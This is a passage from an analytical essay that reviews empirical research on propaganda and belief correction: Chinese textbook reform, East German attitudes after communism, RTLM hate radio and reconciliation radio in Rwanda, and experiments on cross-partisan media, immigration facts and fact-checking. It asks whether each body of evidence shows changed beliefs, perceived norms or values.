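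The results on behaviour are mixed. Students who had used the new books were 5.5 percentage points less likely to have bought stocks, in line with their greater scepticism about markets, but no more likely to vote or to have worked with students from ethnic minorities. Undergraduates have few chances to act politically, however. *Curriculum, Political Participation, and Career Choice* (Li, Luo and Wang, 2025) found larger effects of the same reform in a nationally representative sample of college students: the new curriculum raised the likelihood of joining the Communist Party by 14% and of getting a state-sector job after graduation by 15%. Such careers can also help an attitude persist after the beliefs behind it have gone.

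Some students may have learned what to say without changing their views. Cantoni and colleagues tried to prevent this from affecting the results by running the survey privately online and avoiding questions that resembled exam questions. The answers do not look memorised. The most common rating of local government was 3 out of 5 under both sets of books, but the share of students choosing 4 was nearly 12 percentage points higher under the new ones. Students who disliked risk, and so had more reason to be careful, did not respond differently from the others. But a textbook can also change what students see as the norm, and they may follow that norm even when nobody is watching.

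### Beliefs, meanings and values

Most of the significant effects were on students' beliefs about how China works. The index of honesty and bribery consists largely of factual questions, such as how often people have to make unofficial payments to traffic police and whether village heads care mainly about the rich. It also includes one moral question, whether paying a bribe is an acceptable way to get something done. Students who had used the new books were only 1.8 percentage points more likely to say it is not, which was not a significant difference. Answers to the factual questions in this index did not change significantly on any single question either, so these results don't establish that beliefs changed while values did not.

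The questions about democracy are more informative. The new books made students more doubtful, by about 0.27 standard deviations, that ordinary people can judge who would make a better village head, which is a claim about competence. Answers about whether ordinary people should, in principle, be able to influence who becomes village head moved by 0.03 standard deviations, and the study could probably have detected a change much larger than 0.2. Students seem to have lost some confidence in voters but still believe voters should have a say, as one would expect if their beliefs had changed and their values had not. However, this interpretation rests on a single pair of questions, and answers to a third question about competence, whether ordinary people know which leaders are doing a better job, hardly moved. In a follow-up survey of 347 students who had ignored the online version, the estimated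 effect on doubts about democracy was in the opposite direction, though very imprecise.

Students who had used the new books also rated China a quarter of a point higher on a ten-point scale of how democratic it is. They may have done so partly because they had learned new facts. The word "election" appears twice in the old books and 120 times in the new ones, and students taught from the new ones were 7.9 percentage points more likely to know that villagers elect their heads. But the new books also taught a different meaning of "democracy", in which citizens take part in politics in an orderly way under the leadership of the Communist Party. Someone who adopts that meaning can call China more democratic without believing anything new about its government or wanting anything different from it. Asking students whether voters should be able to remove the ruling party would help separate these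 possibilities, but the researchers avoided asking about multi-party elections because the subject is taboo in China.

Trust in officials is partly a prediction of how they will behave and partly a judgement of them. Scepticism about markets also derives from other beliefs and values. Pupils read in the new textbooks that markets left alone cause waste, instability and wide income gaps, and anyone who believes this and dislikes those outcomes will want more planning. The textbooks had the least clear effect on answers to the questions that come closest to measuring values, which were about identity, the environment and whether people should influence elections.

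The education ministry made a similar distinction when it planned the curriculum. It listed "knowledge" separately from "sentiments, attitudes, and values", and put love of the Party and the nation under the latter. But under "knowledge", it said pupils should know that the Party has always represented the fundamental interests of the overwhelming majority of the Chinese people. A pupil who accepts this as a fact can support the Party out of ordinary concern for the majority, without adopting new values.

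Much of the new material was selective rather than false. Chinese villagers do elect their heads, and many Western economists would agree that unregulated markets can widen income gaps. The distortion came mainly from emphasis. The new books use the word "supervision" 116 times, up from 30, and present the supervision of government as a major feature of Chinese politics, but the frequency of the word doesn't show how much supervision officials actually face. Some statements went beyond selective emphasis, such as the claim that political participation without the Party's leadership inevitably becomes disorderly.

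The correction test is hard to apply to selective teaching because there may be no single error to correct. The survey also did not establish how common bribery is, so students who came to think it rarer may have become more or less accurate. The closest thing to a correction was the information on foreign websites, which many students could read. Those who did had somewhat different political views, but the textbooks affected them about as much as they affected other students.

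The effects had not obviously faded by the survey, when some of the students had been out of high school for almost four years. But those students still lived under the government that had written the books. A later national standard for high schools put even more emphasis on the Party and on traditional culture, according to Sixth Tone's *High Schools Given More Choice, More Languages, More Revolution*.

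### East Germans after communism

East Germany's official picture disappeared within about a year, along with the government that had maintained it. In 1997 and 2002, the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households over many years, asked people who should be responsible for the financial security of the unemployed, the sick, the elderly, families and people who need care. The possible answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces".

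Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, compared the survey answers of people who had lived in East Germany before reunification with those of West Germans. In 1997 East Germans were 15 to 18 percentage points more likely to say that the state should be wholly or mostly responsible for people's financial security, after adjustment for age, education, income and work. By 2002 the gap had shrunk by about 4 to 7 points. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at that pace it would take 20 to 40 years to close.

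The panel repeated the question in 2017, and by then convergence had slowed a great deal. For unemployment, the gap had nearly closed, with 74% of East Germans and 69% of West Germans favouring the state. For family support, the figures were 48% and 35%. For illness, the adjusted gap was still 9.8 points, only 1.5 points smaller than in 2002. At that rate, it would take another 98 years to close. This is not a reliable forecast, because the change since 2002 is small enough to be chance, but it shows how much the earlier estimate depended on a few years of rapid change.

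Individuals changed even less than the population as a whole. Among the 2,327 people who answered in all three years, the gap between East and West Germans did not narrow by a statistically significant amount after 2002. Most of the later narrowing in the population came from younger people replacing older ones. West Germans had also become more favourable to the state, so the gap did not narrow only because East Germans moved toward the earlier Western position.

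Other studies have reached different conclusions about the speed of convergence. *Policy Feedback, Generational Replacement, and Attitudes to State Intervention* (2010), by the sociologist Stefan Svallfors, used a different survey, conducted in 1990, 1996 and 2006. It found that East German attitudes to state intervention quickly converged with West German ones and that younger people in the two regions no longer differed. Differences in the questions and the respondents' ages probably explain some of the disagreement.

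The comparison between East and West is also less reliable than the one between Chinese provinces. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that the two populations already differed in many ways before the Second World War, and that the war and the occupying armies affected them differently. About a fifth of the East German population then fled to the West. If people who disliked a large state were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have favoured the state more even if nobody had changed their mind. These objections make the size of communism's effect uncertain, but they do not easily explain why the same East Germans moved toward Western views between 1997 and 2002, or why the gap was widest among people who had lived longest under the two systems.

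### Economic interest, experience and teaching

East Germans had a material reason to want a generous state, since they were poorer and more likely to lose their jobs. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2005), the working-paper version of their study, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that the East-West gap in attitudes remained after they controlled for economic incentives. Adjusting for unemployment in each person's federal state reduces the estimated effect of an East German past by a quarter to a third. Such adjustments probably miss some of the economic explanation. Two people with the same salary in 1997 could feel very differently about the future if one of them had seen the town's main employer close six years earlier.

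Those closures also make it hard to treat reunification as a correction of false beliefs. East German schools had taught that capitalism brings unemployment, and many of their former pupils became unemployed after 1990, so daily life seemed to confirm part of the old official picture. Because the panel first asked its question in 1997, its data can't be used to separate how much of the gap came from forty years of communism and how much from seven years of upheaval.

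*The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes two explanations that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln considered. East Germans may have been indoctrinated, for example in schools, or they may simply have become used to a state that did a great deal. The respondents' ages count against schools as the main cause. The gap between East and West Germans was widest among people born before 1946, many of whom had finished or nearly finished school when East Germany was founded in 1949. East Germans born between 1961 and 1975 had done most or all of their schooling there, yet they differed less from West Germans their age. Part of this pattern comes from the West, where older people wanted less from the state than younger people. Adults also heard propaganda at work and on television, so the ages do not rule out indoctrination in general.

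In 1997, East Germans who had joined the protests and opposition movements of 1989 and 1990 still favoured state provision more than West Germans did, significantly so in four of the five areas. Former Party members and people who had worked in sensitive government jobs tended to favour it most. The protesters had rejected much of what the government told them, so their support for state provision cannot have depended on trusting the government. But many protesters wanted to reform socialism rather than abolish it, and the panel survey did not ask people about their lives under communism until 2018, so they were recalling events from almost thirty years earlier.

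Even if the attitude came from experience, it could have rested on beliefs. East Germans had lived in a country where the state guaranteed work and childcare, so they knew that a state could do this, whatever they thought of its other claims. Respondents had to say who *should* be responsible, but a sensible answer depends partly on who seems able to do the job. None of these analyses adjusts for what respondents believed about the reliability of governments, employers and insurers, so some people may have preferred state pensions only because private funds seemed unsafe.

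Experiments by Brosig-Koch, Helbach, Ockenfels and Weimann (2011), reported in *Still Different after All These Years*, make a general change in values look less likely. Students played a game in which winners could share money with losers. Students in the East gave less than students in the West, and the difference had not shrunk since the 1990s. If communism had made people care more about others, we would expect eastern students to give more. The survey gap therefore seems to reflect what people expect of the state rather than how generous they are, although a game among students is a narrow test of generosity.

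Some East Germans passed whatever they had acquired on to their children. People born between 1990 and 1999 never lived under communism, but in 2017 those with at least one East German parent were more likely to want the state to provide for families and for the old. There was no clear difference in the other three areas. Once the analysis accounted for where the parents came from, being born in the East made no detectable difference. The parents' answers also predicted their children's, which fits Voigtländer and Voth's suspicion that parents passed Nazi ideas to the youngest of the Nazi-era cohorts. However, the sample contained fewer than 900 people. Parents also hand down beliefs as well as values, so children who grew up hearing how the factory closed in 1991 may want a strong state mainly because of what the story led them to believe about employers.

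## Radio before and after the Rwandan genocide

The Chinese and East German studies relied mostly on survey answers. In Rwanda, researchers have also studied how people behaved while a radio station was spreading false claims about their neighbours, and years later, after people heard broadcasts with the opposite message. This helps to separate the effects that propaganda may have on factual beliefs, perceived norms and values.

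Three men at a roadblock could seize the same family for different reasons. The first believes the family is helping an invading army. The second doubts it, but thinks the whole village expects him to act. The third knows the family is harmless and thinks their lives don't matter. A court would record the same crime for each man, but only the third man's act points to his values, and he may have held them before he listened to the radio.

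### What RTLM broadcast

About a tenth of Rwandans in 1991 were Tutsi. Most of the rest were Hutu, who had dominated the government since independence in 1962. In October 1990 a rebel army of mainly Tutsi refugees, the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), invaded from Uganda. The government and the RPF signed a peace agreement in 1993, but in April 1994 someone shot down the Hutu president's plane, and Hutu extremists seized the government. By the time the RPF defeated them in July, soldiers, militias and civilians had killed at least 500,000 Tutsi, roughly three-quarters of the Tutsi population.

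Hutu hardliners founded the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993, and it attracted listeners with popular music, phone-ins and gossip. Danning (2018) recounts in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* that RTLM's presenters and guests described Tutsis in general as a mortal threat and accused particular civilians of working with the rebels. Once the genocide began, they called for extermination, named people to kill and read out the licence plates of cars in which people were trying to escape. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, describes the core message as "kill or be killed". According to this message, Tutsis were about to take over, so Hutus had to strike first in self-defence.

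This was partly true, since the RPF was a real army and did take power. The central falsehood was that Tutsi civilians were part of the attack, which made killing a neighbour look like defence. In the worked example at the start, this falsehood raises *p*, the perceived danger.

"Kill or be killed" was also a threat to Hutus. Those who refused to take part counted as accomplices of the enemy, and the army and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. Listeners also learned that the new government would not punish anyone for murdering Tutsis or taking their property, which was true. A person with correct beliefs and unchanged values could therefore have joined in out of fear or greed. Presenters called Tutsis *inyenzi*, or cockroaches, and Yanagizawa-Drott thinks such language may have affected preferences directly, by making people want the violence for its own sake.

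### How much of the violence the broadcasts caused

Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills to estimate the station's effect. RTLM had one transmitter in Kigali, the capital, and another on Mount Muhe in the north-west. A hill can block the signal to one village while a nearby village receives it clearly. Yanagizawa-Drott predicted reception with the kind of software broadcast engineers use, then compared villages within the same commune (a local district), adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by how many people local courts later prosecuted in each of 1,065 villages.

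Full reception raised the number of prosecutions by an estimated 62 to 69% compared with no reception. Most villages had poor reception or none, so Yanagizawa-Drott attributed only about 10% of all participation, or some 51,000 people, to the station. The share attributed to the station was 29% for organised violence, mostly by militias, and 6.5% for violence by other civilians. Reception of the government's Radio Rwanda, which carried much less incitement, had no significant effect, so the content of the broadcasts seems to have mattered.

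Much of the militia violence spread from village to village. More people in a village joined the militias' attacks when more people within 10 kilometres could receive RTLM. This spread accounts for about 16,000 of the 22,000 militia members whose participation he attributes to the station. He found no such spread among other civilians. Word of mouth may have carried the false claims to neighbouring villages. But killers also told interviewers that keen militiamen came from neighbouring hills to lead the bigger attacks, and one called their enthusiasm "the toughest pressure" the organisers put on him. A man who joined because of that pressure may never have believed the broadcasts.

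Differences in schooling provide some evidence that beliefs mattered too. The station's effect was about half as large in communes where the share of Hutu household heads with some primary education was six percentage points higher. Yanagizawa-Drott suggests that people who could read had access to less extreme newspapers. If RTLM had worked only by announcing what the authorities wanted, reading other news should have made less difference.

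### Objections to the estimate

The political scientist Scott Straus (2007), in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, rejects the popular view that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide. In a shorter version, *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, he points out that most of the killing happened before early May, while most of the inflammatory broadcasts on record came later. Only four of the 34 transcripts he analysed are known to date from the first month, though eleven are undated.

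Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators in 15 prisons. About 85% of those who answered the question said radio had not led them to take part, and none named it as the most important reason. Most said an official, a local notable or a group of violent men had recruited them in person. The motives they gave included intimidation by other Hutus, obedience, fear of the war, revenge and looting. The minority who said radio had incited them had committed more violence than the others, but that may be because the most violent men liked the station. Prisoners may also lie, and a man whose recruiter had just been listening to RTLM could truthfully say that radio had not persuaded him.

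The two researchers relied on conflicting information about the signal's strength. Straus cites a technician who testified that the Mount Muhe transmitter was weaker than the 100-watt one in Kigali, while Yanagizawa-Drott used a government figure of 1,000 watts. Their conclusions are closer than this suggests. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes nine-tenths of participation to other causes and cites Straus's interviews as evidence that radio persuaded a few local leaders, who recruited the rest. A post on the political science blog Good Authority, *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II*, noted that such an estimate cannot disprove Straus's main argument that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Straus kept his conclusion when he republished *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* in 2019.

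Danning, who worked for a US free-speech organisation when he wrote his article, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans listened in bars, at work and in other people's houses, and many farmed on slopes where the signal was better than at home. One militia member used to sit on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear and then tell people what he had heard. Danning also tested whether knowing a village's reception helps to predict its prosecutions. Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly identified the more violent of two villages 64.4% of the time with reception included and 64.5% of the time without it. Danning adds that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm found no link between coverage and killing when she compared whole communes, although her earlier work had found that killing started sooner in communes with better coverage.

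These results reduce confidence in the 10% figure but do not disprove it. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the estimated effect too small, and a real effect of this size may do little to improve predictions. The estimate also depends on differences between neighbouring villages, which comparisons of whole communes discard. Errors related to the terrain would be more serious. The government had encouraged families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, and if their choices depended on the shape of the land, the reception map could be wrong in ways that bias the estimate.

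Neither side measured values, but events moved so fast that a widespread change in values seems unlikely. In the commune of Maraba, which had poor reception, killing began nearly two weeks after the president's death and one day after his successor visited. Within four days, most of the Tutsi in the area were dead. A sudden change in what people thought the authorities wanted, or would allow, explains this more easily than a moral conversion. Some killers may already have cared little about Tutsi lives. One recalled caring only about the sheet metal, cattle and windows that he and the others could take, which could reflect contempt for the victims or ordinary greed in someone who no longer had to fear the police.

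### A reconciliation drama

Ten years after the genocide, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn"), a radio soap opera about two fictional communities that come into conflict over land and government favours. Censors would not have allowed the writers to mention Hutus and Tutsis, but the parallel was clear. A young couple from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, defying leaders who want war. Other characters explain how violence develops and how people recover from trauma.

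The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck tested the drama's effects in a randomized experiment with 480 adults (*Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, 2009). She matched 12 communities in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to hear *Musekeweya*, while the other heard a soap opera about health. Every month for a year, research assistants played four 20-minute episodes to each group of 40 people. Interviewers then read out statements, and participants pointed to one of four circles to show how strongly they agreed.

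The table gives Paluck's estimates for most of the statements, on a probit scale where positive numbers mean movement toward the drama's message. If a person had a 50% chance of telling their children to marry within their own group, an effect of 0.28 would reduce it to about 40%.

| Statement | Paluck's category | Effect | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass violence grows out of small acts | Belief | 0.04 | .85 |
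| If I stand by while others do evil, I am also responsible | Belief | −0.01 | .38 |
| Marriage between groups contributes to peace | Belief | −0.12 | .47 |
| People can recover from trauma | Belief | −0.15 | .05 |
| I advise my children to marry only within our group | Norm | 0.28 | .01 |
| It is naive to trust | Norm | 0.14 | .04 |
| If we disagree with someone, we should keep quiet | Norm | 0.29 | .01 |
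| I should never talk about my painful experiences | Norm | 0.22 | .04 |
| There is mistrust in my community | Norm | 0.10 | .52 |

Behaviour changed as well. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a portable stereo and tapes of the drama and secretly recorded how people decided to share them. In the health groups, someone typically proposed handing everything to the local authority, and the others agreed. Drama listeners argued more. Paluck counted seven dissenting proposals and seven comments about the group's ability to cooperate across the six drama communities, compared with one of each across the six health communities.

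The answers about mistrust are the clearest example of a norm changing without a belief changing. In private, the health and drama groups agreed equally that there was mistrust in their community. When researchers raised the subject in front of neighbours, 39% of the health groups' comments denied it, compared with 7% of the drama groups' comments. The drama apparently made it easier for people to express their view of their community in public without changing the view itself. Paluck suspects that listening together mattered, because people could see that their neighbours had heard the same ideas and reacted well to them.

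Paluck concludes that efforts to reduce prejudice may do better to target norms than personal beliefs. But her categories do not match the distinction between norms and values. Most of her belief statements are factual, so the lack of change in responses to them is little evidence about values. Some of her norm statements, such as the one about keeping quiet, express what the respondent thinks is right. A listener who had come to value openness would give the same answer as one who had only noticed that openness was now acceptable. The statement about bystanders comes closest to a moral principle, and responses to it did not change. Even those responses partly reflected facts, since people who disagreed often recalled being unarmed and unable to stop the killers.

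Drama listeners also reported more empathy for prisoners, survivors, the poor and political leaders, though the difference was small (3.52 compared with 3.41 on the four-point scale). Paluck took her measurements at the end of the year of listening, so they don't show whether any of these changes lasted.

### Government radio and ethnicity

After the genocide, the RPF government tried to replace ethnic identities with a Rwandan one. It rewrote textbooks, required people to work together on community projects and outlawed "genocide ideology", which the law defines so loosely that mocking someone can count. Radio Rwanda promoted national unity. Critics say people pretend to get along because they fear punishment.

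Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, looked for changes that would be hard to fake. In 2013 and 2014 they tested 438 farmers from 52 villages, about half of whom lived where the terrain let Radio Rwanda's signal through. One test measured how readily people sorted others by ethnicity. Each farmer saw photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men and heard a neutral statement about each, such as that he likes long walks. In a surprise memory test, the farmer then matched statements to faces. Someone who sorts the men by ethnicity will tend to confuse one Tutsi with another. On average, 86% of mistakes stayed within an ethnic group, compared with about 42% expected from random guessing. The share was 10 to 13 percentage points lower in villages with reception, so ethnicity had become less noticeable there but had not disappeared.

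Farmers with reception were also 15.6 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other group as a partner for a shared task. In a game with real money, each sender received about a day's wage and decided how much to entrust to a stranger. Some decided privately, while others had their decisions written on a public board. In private, senders with reception entrusted 47% more to strangers from the other group than senders without it did, but no more to strangers from their own. In villages without reception, senders entrusted over 25% more in public than in private, as one would expect if they were acting on a perceived norm or out of fear. In villages with reception, the amounts were about the same.

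These results suggest that government radio affected more than outward compliance, but it is less certain whether it affected values. The memory test measures attention, and a person can notice ethnicity less without changing how much they care about anyone's welfare. People's willingness to entrust money to a stranger depends on whether they expect the stranger to return it, although Blouin and Mukand acknowledge that concern for others may also play a part.

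These findings offer only limited evidence on lasting change. Ethnic divisions were evidently not fixed, even among people who had lived through a genocide. But Radio Rwanda was still on the air, so the study cannot show what would remain if the broadcasts stopped. The official message is also less uniform than the ban on ethnic talk implies. In *Constructing identity through commemoration*, Gretchen Baldwin describes how the yearly remembrance of the genocide prompts public discussion of ethnic identity, which the state discourages for the rest of the year.

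### What would show a change of values

The correction test from the first section deals with false beliefs, but Rwanda shows why researchers also need to correct perceived norms. The table sets out what to expect from a person who supports harming a group for a single reason.

| Reason for support | After learning that the threat was false | After learning that neighbours disapprove | When nobody will know |
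|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Perceived norm | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Changed value | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Fear of punishment follows the same pattern as a perceived norm if the neighbours would do the punishing. People usually have several reasons at once, so a researcher would have to correct both the facts and the norm, confirm that the person accepted both corrections, and then observe a private choice that affects someone from the other group. Giving money away with no prospect of return would be a better test than the trust game, because the choice should measure concern for the recipient's welfare rather than trust.

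The researcher would also have to show that the value was new, and the RTLM reception map could help. If Hutus who lived in villages with reception in 1994 still gave less to Tutsi strangers than Hutus from similar villages without it, and both groups now held accurate beliefs about the genocide, the broadcasts might have had a lasting effect on values.

Even that comparison would have a serious flaw, because Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that the villages with radio reception also had more killers. Radical acts often come from people without radical opinions, and someone who has killed a neighbour has a strong motive to decide afterwards that the neighbour deserved it. Any contempt that remained in those villages could come from taking part in the killing rather than from believing the radio.

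## Experiments that change what people watch or correct what they believe

Governments that change what people believe usually change many other things at the same time, which makes the evidence from Germany, China and Rwanda hard to interpret. In an experiment, researchers can change someone's news or correct a single belief, leave everything else alone, and see whether the person's attitudes change. These experiments are as close as anyone has come to the correction test, but they are short, and most measure views on policies and politicians rather than values.

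### Paying Fox News viewers to watch CNN

For a four-week experiment before the 2020 presidential election, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, who said they would watch its rival CNN if paid. They published the study as *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025). Participants watched about 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans, according to the journalism magazine CJR (2022).

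Broockman and Kalla randomly chose 304 people to be paid $15 an hour to watch CNN in the evenings, and left the other 459 to watch what they liked. Viewers had to pass quizzes about the programmes to get the money. The researchers told Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, that viewers answered 12.4 of 15 questions correctly on average, so they evidently watched. Viewers averaged 5.8 hours of CNN a week.

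Yale Alumni Magazine reported that paid viewers were 6 percentage points more likely than the others to believe that other countries had controlled the pandemic better than the United States, and 6 points less likely to believe that Joe Biden would end police funding. They were also 7 points more likely to support voting by mail. This difference would be expected if that support derives from factual beliefs, because Fox had presented postal voting as open to fraud, while CNN had presented it as largely secure.

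Attitudes less tied to that month's news changed less. Ratings of Donald Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer", but the researchers found no effect on how people voted or which party they identified with. Lempinen (2022) reports in *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* that views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed. Paid viewers did come to rate the pandemic as more important than the harm done by racial protests. This apparent change in priorities may not reflect a change in values, because someone who learns that a disease is spreading faster can worry about it more without valuing health any more.

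Two months later, most of the paid viewers had returned to Fox and their opinions had almost completely reverted, though Kalla has described the later data as inconclusive. Broockman and Kalla think that partisan channels keep "replenishing" their viewers' beliefs. If so, the opinions that changed depended on continued coverage, and Fox had not permanently altered the values behind them. Any lasting effect of Fox on values would have to be in the attitudes that watching CNN did not change. But viewers may have held those attitudes before they started watching Fox, since people who are already conservative tend to choose it.

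Both channels left out stories that embarrassed their own side. CNN, for example, gave little time to the agreements Trump had helped to arrange between Israel and two Arab states. Switching channels may therefore have made some of the paid viewers' beliefs less accurate while correcting others.

### Longer experiments in Türkiye and China

In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) describe a seven-month experiment in Türkiye, which holds elections but where allies of the ruling party, the AKP, own most of the large news outlets. The researchers recruited people through Facebook and randomly assigned some of them to follow an outlet from the other side of politics. Participants followed the outlet on social media, received three of its headlines a week through an app and could earn money in monthly quizzes. The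 researchers surveyed people again at least a year after the experiment ended. The main comparison covers 3,171 people, including a control group.

Opponents of the government who followed a pro-government outlet rated the AKP 0.19 points higher on a five-point scale at the end of the seven months, and 0.20 points higher at the later follow-up. At both times they were also 5 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for it. Supporters of the government who followed an independent outlet initially rated the AKP 0.14 points lower and were 6 percentage points less likely to say they would vote for it, though both estimates were borderline significant. Most of these changes among supporters had faded by the follow-up.

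Continued reading may explain why some of the changes lasted. A year later, people who had followed pro-government outlets were still 17 points more likely than the control group to read their assigned outlet often. But people who had followed independent outlets also kept reading more independent news, and their attitudes still drifted back. Bowles and colleagues suspect that pro-government outlets persuade better because they cover more subjects and participants found them more entertaining. Only about 45% of participants answered the follow-up, although dropout was similar across groups.

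Some of the results come closer to values. After seven months, people who had followed pro-government outlets were 0.12 standard deviations more satisfied than the control group with how democracy worked in Türkiye, and they considered press freedom a less important issue. But they were no less likely to believe that opposition parties were in danger, that people had to censor themselves or that the president ignored the law. This suggests that they saw the same abuses but gave them less weight.

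These participants may simply have been more satisfied because they thought the government was achieving more, as they also rated the AKP's performance on eight policy issues 0.14 standard deviations higher. Support for democratic principles did not change overall, but it fell by 0.15 standard deviations among people whose political loyalties were already weak. One question in that measure was whether the state should ban disruptive parties, and the answer depends partly on how disruptive a person believes the parties are. These results come from the end of the seven months, and nobody then corrected what participants had read. The study shows that a new source of news can shift political attitudes for more than a year, but it does not test whether accurate information would shift them back.

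In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. Access alone had little effect, because few students used it to read foreign news. But when the researchers also spent a few months rewarding students for reading such news, many kept reading after the rewards stopped, and they came to trust the government less. Many of the attitudes these students had formed under censorship therefore changed in response to new information. However, the students were young and had chosen to keep reading.

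### Correcting beliefs about immigrants

Other researchers have corrected specific false beliefs, most often about immigration. The political scientist John Sides wrote on Good Authority that Americans in one survey thought 28% of the population was foreign-born, when the true figure was 12%. People who give higher estimates also tend to be more hostile to immigration, so one might expect the correct figure to soften their views.

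Correcting people's false beliefs mostly does not change their attitudes. In *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019) ran seven survey experiments over 11 years and found that correct information had no consistent effect on attitudes toward immigration. Their 2016 draft describes four of these experiments, all with non-Hispanic Americans. Some respondents guessed the size of the immigrant population, some read the correct figure, some did both and some did neither. All of them then said whether the country should admit more or fewer immigrants, on a scale where 5 meant "decreased a lot".

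In 2006, people who guessed and then saw the correct figure averaged 3.74, compared with 3.51 for those who only guessed, so the correction seemed to harden their views. In 2008, the difference was in the opposite direction, with people who read the figure averaging 3.53 and those who guessed averaging 3.83. The combined results of two larger experiments in 2010, with 1,863 people in total, showed no significant difference. The correction did not have the greatest effect on people who overestimated most, even in a group whose median guess was 50%. It would be expected to if overestimates had been driving hostility.

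Hopkins and colleagues suggest that false beliefs about immigration result from attitudes toward it, whereas the usual account is that the beliefs cause the attitudes. Someone who dislikes immigration may report a high number of immigrants because it fits with that dislike. Correcting the number would then leave the dislike in place.

The number of immigrants may also be the wrong fact to correct. In *Does Information Change Attitudes Toward Immigrants?*, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal (2020) corrected five beliefs at once: how many immigrants there were, and how many were without legal status, unemployed, in prison or unable to speak English. The 1,193 Americans in their first experiment guessed on average that about 24% of immigrants were unemployed. Half then learned that the figure was around 6%, along with the other four corrections.

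This improved people's attitudes to legal immigrants, mostly among Republicans and others who had started with negative views. In a second experiment, with a different online sample, the effects were still present four weeks later, even though Ubfal told Dolan (2020, *Researchers uncover a simple way to positively affect attitudes towards immigration*) that people had by then begun to overestimate slightly again. In a 2016 version of the study, Grigorieff, Roth and Ubfal reported no overall change in policy preferences, but Republicans did become more willing to increase legal immigration. So for at least some of these people, opposition to immigration was partly derived from beliefs about what immigrants were like.

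Accurate information can fail to change people's views because it also makes them think about the subject. In *Immigration and Redistribution*, the economists Alesina, Miano and Stantcheva surveyed people in six Western countries, who greatly overestimated the number of immigrants and thought them poorer and more dependent on welfare than they were. Asking about immigration before redistribution made respondents less supportive of helping the poor and less generous when they could give to charity. Telling them the true number of immigrants and where they came from did not increase their support for redistribution, since it mainly made them think about immigrants. A story about a hard-working immigrant was more effective but did not fully offset the effect of raising the topic.

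In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) gave Americans accurate information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare and again found little change in attitudes. They attribute this to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", in which a person who loses one objection to immigration moves on to another.

### Fact-checking politicians

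Correcting a politician's misleading claims can likewise change what voters believe without reducing their support for the politician. During the French presidential campaign of 2017, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues studied 2,480 voters. They showed some of them misleading claims about refugees by Marine Le Pen, the far-right candidate, some official statistics on the same points, and some both. *Facts, Alternative Facts, and Fact Checking in Times of Post-Truth Politics* (2020) reported that Le Pen's claims increased support for her. Adding the official statistics corrected voters' knowledge but did not reduce their support or change the policy conclusions they drew.

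The official figures alone did not reduce support for Le Pen either, although voters learned from them. Barrera and colleagues think that anything that drew attention to immigration, including a correction, may have helped a candidate known for opposing it. If so, voters could have moved toward her without holding a false belief or changing their values, and support that persisted after a correction may not be an attitude that outlasted the belief that produced it.

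*Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (Nyhan, Porter and colleagues, 2019) tested fact-checks of two claims Trump made in 2016, one in his convention speech and one in a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people felt about him. A supporter who had chosen Trump for his judges or tax cuts had no reason to abandon him over one wrong statistic.

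Support for a politician can fall when the evidence against him is stronger. *Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change* (Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues in which support for both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders fell after people learned that the politician had made four times as many false statements as true ones. A long record of false statements is better evidence about a politician's honesty than one correction, which shows only that he was wrong once.

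Vlasceanu and colleagues also looked at behaviour. They asked 183 people to rate 16 statements about health and divide $100 among related campaigns, then gave them evidence about which statements were true and let them divide the money again. People whose beliefs changed moved money accordingly. In a second experiment, with 393 people and political statements, Democrats did this only on topics that Democrats tend to care about. Republicans did not do it on either party's topics, though the sample included only 137 Republicans. The campaigns in both experiments were fictitious. People also made their second choices straight after seeing the evidence, so the experiments do not show whether the new preferences lasted.

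The earlier example of the person deciding whether to restrict a minority's rights helps explain why beliefs so often change without anything else changing. That person supports the restrictions whenever their estimate of the danger is above 0.3. A correction that lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 removes a third of the perceived danger, and a survey would show a clear change of belief. But the person still supports the restrictions, for the same reasons and with the same values.

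### Impressions that outlast a correction

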